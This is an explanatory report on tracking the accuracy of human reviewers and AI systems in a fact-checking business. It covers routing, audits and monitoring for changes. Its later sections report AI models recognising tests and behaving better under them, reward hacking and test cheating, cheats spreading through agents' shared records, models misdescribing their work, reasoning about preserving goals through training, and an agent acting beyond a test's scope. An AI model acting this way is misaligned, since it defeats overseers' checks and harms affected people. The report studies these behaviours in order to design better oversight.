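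In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) compared two ways to use a small number of gold cases: using them all at the start, or saving some for later checks. They used data from 49 workers, who had answered an average of 134 questions each. With 15 gold cases per worker, predictions of a worker's next result were correct 58.6% of the time when the checks were spread out and 56.1% when they were all at the start. With 25 or more, the two methods were within a percentage point of each other. A company that tests new reviewers on gold cases when they start should save some for later, especially if it has few.

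Large falls in accuracy within a session may be uncommon. Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 became less accurate by more than 10 percentage points from the first half to the second, but nine of them had passed the attention checks. Reviewers who work six hours a day have much more time to tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Yin and Chen write in *Predicting Crowd Work Quality under Monetary Interventions* that boredom, learning and changes in pay can also affect crowd workers within a session.

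Suppose Ben is right on 85% of medical claims in the morning and 75% in the afternoon. His row in the matrix shows 80%, and the AI system is right on 75%, so the router sends him medical claims all day. In the afternoon, each review costs the company $6 and doesn't improve accuracy on average.

Mou and colleagues adapted learning to defer to this problem. Their classifier stays the same, but the router's score for "defer" can change during a session. One version has a separate "defer" score for each position in the session. Another uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier inputs, including whether the expert's latest answer was right. That result is available only for cases sent to the expert, so for other cases the network uses the last known result.

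Training required an expert answer for every photograph, so Mou and colleagues simulated the experts using the accuracy curves of three real annotators. Each simulated expert answered correctly with the probability on its curve, regardless of what the photograph showed. The table shows the combined accuracy of the classifier and expert.

| | Sharp late decline | Brief lapse | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
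| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, results every 10 steps | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The gains over ordinary learning to defer ranged from 0.9 to 3.5 points. Most of the gain remained even when the network received no feedback on whether the expert was right. The expert's accuracy followed the same curve in training and testing, so the network had already learned when this expert gets worse. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, but the accuracy curves came from those same answers, so it remains unclear how well the method would predict the same person's accuracy in their next session.

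The recurrent network helped less when an expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. When Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, the network's lead over ordinary learning to defer fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points for the second annotator and from 0.9 to 0.2 for the third. Knowing the expert's recent results added 0.2 to 0.6 points during the lapse. A company can therefore plan for afternoon fatigue more easily than for an unexpected bad day. It could start by keeping separate morning and afternoon records for each reviewer. An employer could also use such records to police individual workers, so Mou and colleagues recommend using them only for routing.

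### When a new model replaces the old one

A new version of an AI system makes only some of the fact-checking company's records out of date. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that evaluators can often reuse task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures, but that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence if the model has changed materially. A revised prompt or a new search index can also require new tests. The company can keep its task types and gold cases, but it needs a new row for the AI system and a new confidence threshold. It should also recheck its reviewers' accuracy on routed cases, because the new version may send them different cases.

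Older models' records can provide a first estimate of a new model's accuracy. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from a matrix of earlier models' scores. It tested this on 27 newly released models, using for each one only the models released before it and up to ten of its own scores. The new model's own scores improved the predictions more than additional older models did. Each score summarises a whole benchmark, so ten scores represent far more testing than ten gold cases.

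The tests also have to cover everything the new version does, including its web searches. If the company gives the new version search results saved from the old one, it tests only how well the new version reads evidence. In use, the new version would choose its own searches and might miss the page that settles the question. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (2026) studies this shortcut for AI systems that find places to click on a screen. It concludes that a good result on evidence selected by the old model is not enough by itself to certify the new model.

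To find out whether the new version is less accurate, the company needs to check only the cases on which the two versions disagree. If they give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so the case contributes nothing to the difference in accuracy. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a testing procedure on this fact. Write $\rho$ for the share of cases on which the versions disagree and $\Delta$ for the increase in the error rate. Then

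$$|\Delta|\leq\rho.$$

If the old and new versions of a model disagree on 1% of cases, their accuracies can't differ by more than 1 percentage point. A company that would accept a 2-point loss can approve the update without checking which answers are correct, if it has compared enough cases to be confident that the versions disagree on less than 2% of them.

Suppose instead that the versions disagree on 500 of 10,000 sentences, or 5%. The company checks 100 of the 500 at random and finds the new version right on 55 and the old one right on 45. The estimated gain is 5% × (55 − 45)/100 = 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. Sampling from all 10,000 sentences would have required about 2,000 checks for the same precision, because the versions would have agreed on about 1,900 of them.

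Balachandran tested the procedure on 785 pairs of old and new models, including small language models. The procedure approved 56% of harmless updates without any checked answers. When it needed checked answers, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 for random checking. It detected 98.6% of the harmful updates and raised no false alarms.

The procedure only shows whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, so small losses could still add up over a series of updates unless the company also limits the total. Equal overall accuracy can hide a fall on one task type, so each type needs its own test. Two versions that give identical verdicts can have different confidence scores, which would make the router send different cases to people. The procedure's main guarantee doesn't cover confidence scores or open-ended answers that a judge has to grade.

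Randomness in a model's answers can also produce disagreement. Yorke ran GPT-4o five times with the same set-up and found that pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average. A company with a 2-point tolerance therefore could not approve even an unchanged model based only on its disagreement rate. Taking the majority verdict from several runs would probably reduce this disagreement.

### When the provider doesn't announce the change

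A company that rents access to a model may not know when the model has changed. Providers often modify models without notice for safety, to cut costs or because their hardware changed, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). In three incidents in 2025, altered system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model) reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on X. xAI attributed two to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

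*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 rented model services from ten providers every hour for over four months. At six of the providers, it detected between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per service per year. A company that uses three such services might expect about two to seven changes a year.

The monitor sends the model the letter "x" and requests a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply. It records the logarithms of the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between requests, so the monitor averages them over several requests and compares the result with an earlier batch. It then repeatedly shuffles results between the two batches to see how often chance alone would produce an equally large difference. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring costs about 14 cents a year, compared with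 $332 for a method that repeats 100 algebra questions.

The inexpensive test distinguished deliberately altered models from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the algebra questions. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, as 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* offers an alternative that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where even a tiny change to the model greatly alters that output.

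Neither test shows whether accuracy has risen or fallen, and a harmless change of hardware can trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the company should rerun its gold cases. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the company should also record which version produced each result. Yorke used undated model names and ran the repeat tests about five months after the originals, so the study can't separate the effects of different set-ups from changes in the model.

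### When different cases arrive

A change in the mix of task types can change the AI system's overall accuracy, but every cell in the matrix remains correct. Suppose 70% of the sentences concern dates and figures, 20% are medical claims and 10% are quotations. With the accuracies in the invented matrix (95%, 75% and 60%), the AI system is right on 87.5% of them. If the shares change to 40%, 40% and 20%, its overall accuracy falls to 80%. The company only has to recalculate the average and check that it has enough reviewers.

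A change in the mix of cases within one task type is harder to notice. Suppose the AI system is 95% accurate on drug names and 55% accurate on dosages, and medical claims are split equally between the two, so its accuracy on medical claims is 75%. If a new customer's questions raise the share of dosages to 80%, that accuracy falls to 63% without any change to the AI system, but the matrix still shows 75%.

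The company can monitor some signs without checking any answers, such as the topics of the sentences, their length and the AI system's confidence. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) presents a method that uses this kind of information to estimate a new model's accuracy on a new, unlabelled set of cases. The method learns from other models and datasets with known answers. The paper tests it on image classification and on turning questions into database queries, and recommends it for routine screening of models.

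Such estimates could miss a change in the facts. A sentence about a country's prime minister can be true in May and false in June, even though its wording and the model's confidence stay the same. Gold cases go out of date for the same reason, so the company should put an expiry date on answers that may change. Otherwise, correct new verdicts could look like a fall in accuracy.

### Errors on cases that nobody checks

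Routing makes errors harder to detect in the cases the AI system handles alone, because the company learns most about the cases it sends to people. Suppose the router sends 1,500 of the day's 10,000 sentences to reviewers, and the AI system's verdicts are wrong on 600 of them. The AI system handles the other 8,500 alone and makes 650 errors. If an update doubled the errors in the sentences it handles alone but left those in the reviewed sentences unchanged, the reviewers' results would not change.

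The remedy is an audit sample, a set of cases picked at random and checked regardless of what the router decided. If the company audits 2% of the 8,500 sentences, it checks 170 and finds 13 errors on an average day. Adding these to the 600 errors from the routed sentences would give 613 errors in 1,670 checked sentences, or 37%. This would overstate the error rate, because difficult sentences are greatly overrepresented among those checked.

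The company should instead weight each checked case by one over its chance of being checked. Write $\pi_i$ for that chance, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the AI system was wrong on case $i$ and 0 if it was right. For $N$ cases, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{checked}}\frac{e_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Every routed sentence has a weight of 1, and every audited sentence has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 because it represents 50 sentences that the AI system handled alone. The estimate is (600 × 1 + 13 × 50)/10,000 = 12.5%, which is the true rate in this example. On a single day, the estimate's standard error would be about 1.7 percentage points, nearly all from the audit.

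The chance of a check can differ between cases, as long as the company records it and it is never zero. The company might audit 10% of medical claims and 1% of everything else, then give each audited case a weight of 10 or 100 respectively. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, since a single error with a weight of 100 adds one percentage point to the estimate for 10,000 cases. *HERO* (2026), a method for evaluating generative models with historical data, also depends on known chances of selection. It uses trusted labels from a random sample of past cases to identify which less trusted labellers are accurate. Random selection also helps if an AI system behaves differently when checks are predictable.

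A reviewer's accuracy estimate can also become outdated when the router stops sending them cases. If Ben has a bad month and his score on medical claims falls to 70%, the router stops sending him medical claims. He may recover the next week, but the matrix will show 70% indefinitely because he gets no cases that could raise it. Mou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method and suggest sending the expert an occasional case to gather new results.

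*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) makes such occasional tests part of the router, which learns during use as experts come and go and their accuracy changes. For each case, the router chooses among the possible answers and the available experts. It usually picks the option with the best score, but on a small share of cases it picks at random from all of them. It receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right, and learns from these results using the same one-over-probability weights as the audit.

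In one version, the share of random choices after $t$ cases is $t^{-1/3}$, or one half if that is smaller. This is 10% after 1,000 cases and 1% after a million. At 1%, choosing randomly among two possible verdicts and ten reviewers would send each reviewer about eight of the company's 10,000 daily sentences. Dang and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that the system's extra loss compared with the best fixed rule grows at most in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ cases. With eight times as many cases, this limit is four times as high, so the limit on the average extra loss per case halves.

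One test of a routing system used 100,000 news stories in four categories. Each of three simulated experts knew two of the categories and guessed on the others, and their specialities changed during the test. The system's accuracy rose as the test went on, and the experts it chose were usually right. Real reviewers' specialities probably change less neatly.

Two of the company's twelve options are the verdicts "accurate" and "inaccurate", so choosing among all twelve at random would give a sentence an arbitrary verdict a sixth of the time. An audit avoids this because the AI system's verdict stands until someone checks it. The company can therefore choose at random only among reviewers, and give each of them ten gold cases a week. Those results would also help to show any loss of skill over months.

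### How long a fall in accuracy goes unnoticed

Suppose the AI system alone handles 1,000 sentences a day about dates and figures, and the company audits 20 of them, which takes one reviewer 48 minutes. Each day, the company counts the errors in its most recent $n$ audited sentences and raises an alarm if there are at least $k$. If the error rate is $e$, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(X\geq k)=1-\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{j}e^j(1-e)^{n-j}.$$

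The company wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm on any given day, and at least an 80% chance of an alarm once all $n$ sentences come from after accuracy fell. The table shows the fewest full days of audits that meet both conditions for a large and a small fall.

| | From 95% to 85% | From 99.9% to 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Audited sentences counted | 60 | 1,120 |
| Errors expected before the fall | 3.0 | 1.1 |
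| Errors expected after the fall | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| Errors that raise an alarm | 7 or more | 4 or more |
| Chance of a false alarm | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Chance of an alarm after the fall | 82% | 81% |
| Time needed | 3 days | 56 days |
| Extra errors by then | about 300 | about 224 |

The larger fall adds 100 errors a day, and the audit will probably reveal it within three days. The smaller one adds four errors a day but takes about two months to notice. The total number of extra errors before detection is similar, so a very accurate system isn't necessarily safer to leave alone. If each error could seriously harm someone, 224 extra errors may be far too many.

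Auditing 200 sentences a day would shorten the delay but take eight hours of reviewers' time a day. The company would probably notice the larger fall on the first day and the smaller one within six days, after about 24 extra errors. It could instead concentrate its checks on the sentences where an error would do most harm, and use the weights to correct the overall estimate.

These figures assume that the audit is always right. If the auditor makes a mistake on 1% of sentences, the AI system's apparent error rate is about 1.1% before the smaller fall and 1.5% after it, because most of the apparent errors are the auditor's. Noticing the fall with 20 audits a day would then take roughly eight months. The company can avoid much of this delay by having a second person check every apparent error, which adds little work when errors are rare.

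Daily counts overlap, so false alarms tend to come in runs. A 3% chance each day still means about 11 false-alarm days in an average year. The company should respond to an alarm first with a larger audit, and suspend the AI system only if the audit confirms that accuracy has fallen or the possible harm is too great to wait for the result.

### Choosing how much of the old record to keep

An alarm shows that accuracy has probably changed, but the router also needs a new estimate. There are three common ways to update the record:

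- A sliding window uses only the most recent cases, such as the last 200.
- Discounting keeps every case but gives older ones less weight, for example 1% less for each new case.
- Resetting discards the old results and starts again.

When accuracy is steady, a window of 200 cases and a discount of 1% per case give about equally precise estimates, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points at 95% accuracy. The table shows the average estimate after accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, with 20 audited cases a day. The last column shows the estimate if the company reset the record on the day of the fall.

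| Time since the fall | Window of 200 | Discount of 1% per case | Reset (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 94.0% | 93.2% | 85% (8.0 points) |
| 3 days | 92.0% | 90.5% | 85% (4.6 points) |
| 10 days | 85.0% | 86.3% | 85% (2.5 points) |

Discounting reacts sooner here, but old results still affect the discounted estimate after they have left the window. A reset estimate is right on average from the first day but very imprecise until more results arrive. A shorter window would also react faster but would likewise be less precise.

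Jung and Lease's 2015 study gives some evidence for discounting. Between gold cases, their model estimated whether the worker's unchecked answers were right and learned from those estimates. When the gold cases were spread out, dividing each estimate's weight by the number of answers since the last gold case improved predictions by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The benefit tended to be larger for workers whose results varied more.

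A reset makes most sense when the company knows the date of a change, as with a new model or a revised prompt. Discounting suits reviewers, who usually change gradually, though the company should keep separate records by time of day for a reviewer who tires every afternoon. In any case, the company should keep the original results with their dates so it can recalculate the estimates if it later learns of an unannounced update.

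An accuracy record that has just been reset can overstate how reliable the system is. If a new version gets its first 20 audited cases right, its measured accuracy is 100%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is only 86%. Raising that bound to 95% takes about 60 cases without an error. Until then, the company could keep using the old version if it is still available, or use the lower bound in the routing rule and send more cases to human reviewers.

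## When an AI system's behaviour depends on whether it is checked

If the fact-checking company checks 3,000 of its AI system's verdicts at random and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three: when $n$ random checks find no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A system that fails at rate $p$ has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of getting through $n$ checks without a failure. This chance falls to 5% when

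$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit applies to unchecked cases only if they come from the same distribution as the checked ones. That means both groups must have the same mix of cases, and the system must behave the same way on both.

Suppose that a system never fails on cases it takes for tests, and fails at rate $p$ on all others. It takes a share $r$ of the checked cases for tests, and a share $s$ of the unchecked ones. Its failure rate is then $(1-r)p$ on checked cases and $(1-s)p$ on unchecked ones. If $n$ checks find no failures, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on unchecked cases is below

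$$\frac{1-s}{1-r}\cdot\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Checked cases taken for tests | Unchecked cases taken for tests | Limit after 3,000 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 0.18% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 10% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% | no useful limit |

If a system classifies half of its checks as likely tests, this does not bias the estimate as long as it classifies half of real cases the same way. The estimate fails when the system can distinguish checks from real cases. If it recognises every check, three million clean checks provide no more evidence about its behaviour on real cases than 3,000 do.

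### Why the crowd platforms' remedies don't carry over

Crowd workers, too, may take more care over gold questions they recognise. Platforms usually respond by making gold questions look like ordinary work, drawing them from a large pool and retiring those many workers have seen. They can also give the same ordinary case to several workers and compare the answers, which makes every such case a partial check.

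These remedies work because crowd workers are separate people. One worker may recognise a gold question when another doesn't, and they have to communicate to share what they know. Copies of an AI model all start with the same ability to recognise a test. Comparing their answers reveals little, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Retiring a gold question may not help either if it is already in the next model's training data.

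### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to link that awareness to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

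If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of checks as tests and never mistook a real case for one, the upper limit on its failure rate after 3,000 clean checks would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.18%. This assumes that the model is equally likely to fail on checks it recognises and checks it doesn't. But scenarios that offer a strong temptation may also be the easiest to recognise, in which case the limit would be higher.

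The 43% figure doesn't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, and cheema mainly objects that the system card barely addresses this. Either is possible. OpenAI describes how a model can correctly recognise that it is being tested on alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

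*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly. It compared results on a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
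| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A company that tested Fable 5.2 only on tasks with this label would have underestimated its cheating on the unlabelled ones by a factor of about five. The same mistake would have made little difference with Fable 5.1. The results come from a few days' work on a single honeypot, and peralice calls them very tentative. The 34% may also be too low, since the model could have suspected a test even without the label.

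Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can appear quickly in other developers' models too. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. A company that finds no sign of it in one version of a model therefore has to check the next version as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

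### How often models cheat

Cheating is a particular problem for an accuracy record because a successful cheat counts as a success. If an agent passes 95 of 100 checks but cheated on eight of those 95, it did the work properly only 87 times. If the company takes its gold sentences from a published dataset, an AI fact-checker that searches the web might find the answers, and its score would then overstate its accuracy on new sentences.

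The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, which require a model to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% across five models, according to *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026). AISI treats the rates as minimums because the AI monitor that found the attempts may have missed some. More capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a great deal.

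Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, shows a much wider range. The benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The table shows seven of the 20 models, and some of its figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

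| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A good result for one model is a poor guide to other models from the same developer, as the three Gemini models illustrate. It is also a poor guide to the same model on other tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same result in this table, but on a benchmark that peralice was helping to develop, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. A cheating rate therefore describes a model on a particular set of tasks, much as a cell in the worker-task matrix does.

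None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Gray Swan's private test items stay out of training data, but a model might still recognise a new item as a test. Tasks that offer a shortcut are also probably more common in a test of cheating than in ordinary work.

The evidence from ordinary use consists mostly of complaints. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, the technical term for this kind of cheating. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many runs passed without incident, and cheats that users didn't notice are missing. The collection suggests that agents cheat outside tests, but it can't show how often.

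### When one agent's cheating spreads to others

A model's behaviour can also depend on what other agents have got away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

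In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier programs, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The table shows results for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
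| A cheat that had gone through an AI reviewer | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid's two explanations are that the "accepted" label acts as permission and that the record supplies a working method. The high rate of copying after a reversal suggests that the method matters even without permission.

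The cheating rate went from 4% to 94% even though the model and its instructions against cheating stayed the same. A company that measured this model alone and then used it in a team with a shared record would have a badly misleading entry in its matrix. It should test agents in the arrangement they will work in, and spread its checks over many teams, because cheating came in clusters. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

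The effect wasn't universal. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. By the rule of three, its cheating rate on such problems is below about 3.6%, but this limit doesn't apply to peralice's benchmark, where the same model cheated in roughly 30% of runs.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest program could pass. Fact-checking rarely gives an AI system a task it can't pass honestly, though a gold sentence with a wrong answer comes close. The habit of cheating also faded in some conditions. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were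 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each case might therefore prevent much of the carry-over.

### Reasoning about training

A company may use its reviewers' corrections to train the next version of its AI system, as developers often do. Training then reinforces the behaviour that reviewers see, and a model could adjust its behaviour in response.

Højmark and Newman (2026) describe transcripts they read at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The model occasionally considered that its answers might be used in training, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in later models. The researchers hadn't tried to elicit this reasoning, and the tasks didn't mention training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted.

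Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them afterwards. Its record until then would be excellent. They describe the reasoning as occasional, and they didn't find GLM-5.3 carrying out such a plan. Their finding shows that a current model can consider the link between its actions and its training without being prompted to, but not how often this affects a model's reliability in use.

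Another experiment, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about grading. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that its developers valued honesty but that the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. In a coding task, each copy had to promise not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish. With a late training version of OpenAI's o3, the copy taught that the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise in 87% of cases, and the copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty broke it in 9%, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. This version mostly followed the grader rather than its developers, but it is an older model and the dilemma was artificial.

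### Checks that look the same as normal use

The simplest protection against test recognition is to choose which cases to check after the AI system has answered. The system then can't detect the audited cases, because nothing distinguishes them from other cases when it handles them. In the formula, $r$ equals $s$, and the limit returns to $3/n$. Gold cases and pre-release tests lack this protection, so the company should trust them less than audits of live work when the results disagree.

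At 170 audited sentences a day, the company would need about 18 days without an error to reach 3,000, and an update during that time would restart the count. Even then, an error rate of 0.1% would mean eight or nine errors a day among the 8,500 sentences that the AI system handles alone. An audit also comes too late to prevent harm from the cases it examines. This matters little when the company can correct a sentence afterwards, but it matters a great deal when an agent deletes files or sends money.

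An auditor also has to recognise failures, and the AI system's own account can make this harder. In some of Fable 5.2's flagged runs, the model described its solutions as using different numbers from those in its code, so when peralice first read these runs, the grader seemed to have made mistakes. Auditors should therefore look at what the system did before reading its account.

### Evidence from outside the system

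Some work can be checked by its outcome, without relying on what the AI system reports. A company can compare a payment with the bank statement, or run a program on tests that its author never saw. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies this idea to cheating. It adds shortcuts to computing tasks and uses software to detect when a model takes them. This avoids relying on human inspectors or AI judges, both of which can be wrong. However, it covers only the shortcuts that the researchers built in, and a model might recognise the tasks as tests.

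An outcome check catches only the failures that its chosen measure reveals. In Vaid's experiments, an automatic check accepted every program that passed the visible tests, including the cheats, which helped the cheats spread. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Many of the fact-checking company's sentences have no later event to check against, so the company would have to rely on customers' corrections, which cover only the errors that customers notice.

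The router can also use signals that the AI system doesn't produce, such as the type of case, the customer and the systems that an action would affect. These are safer grounds for routing than the AI system's own reports or confidence scores, because its answer doesn't change them. AISI found that models described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time when asked about them, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempt. In the study by Xu and colleagues, confidence scores were no better than chance on the deception tasks.

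A separate AI monitor is another option. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments worked well on clear violations, but a monitor can share blind spots with the system it watches, and AISI expects that both monitors and manual review may become less effective as models improve.

### Human review of severe cases

The company can require human review of cases where a failure would be very costly, however good the AI system's record is. Suppose a review costs 6 dollars, as before, and reviewers stop 80% of failures. If the failure rate is $p$ and a failure costs $L$ dollars, review is worthwhile when $0.8\,p\,L>6$. A cautious company would set $p$ to the upper limit from the rule of three. The table applies this to 3,000 clean checks, assuming the system mistakes 10% of real cases for tests.

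| Checked cases taken for tests | Upper limit on failures | Review is worthwhile if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 7,500 dollars |
| 90% | 0.9% | 833 dollars |
| 99% | 9% | 83 dollars |
| 100% | 90% | 8 dollars |

Even a perfect record on checks that the AI system can't tell apart from unchecked cases doesn't justify leaving an action unreviewed if a failure could cost 100,000 dollars. The easier the checks are to recognise, the weaker the record is as evidence of how the system behaves unchecked, and the more the decision to review has to depend on the possible harm.

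In the collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, an AI classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. If severe failures are similarly rare among a company's own cases, reviewers could check them all. If the fact-checking company reserved 100 daily reviews for potentially severe cases, it would reach about nine fewer correct verdicts a day, the same loss as from its practice reviews of routine sentences.

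But those ratings describe harm that had already happened, and a router has to estimate severity in advance. Deleting a file to free up space can look like routine maintenance even when another team will need the file. The company, not the AI system, should therefore classify actions by the worst harm they could cause, taking into account factors such as whether they are irreversible or affect people outside the company.

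Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs of an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases were off. In nine runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company later raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents.

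Requiring a person to approve any action outside the simulated network could have stopped those actions, if the software enforced the requirement. A rule based on the model's past accuracy at such tasks might not have stopped them, because the task was an ordinary one for the model. AISI no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests. Where an AI system doesn't need the ability to do severe harm, removing that ability is more dependable than asking a reviewer to catch every misuse.
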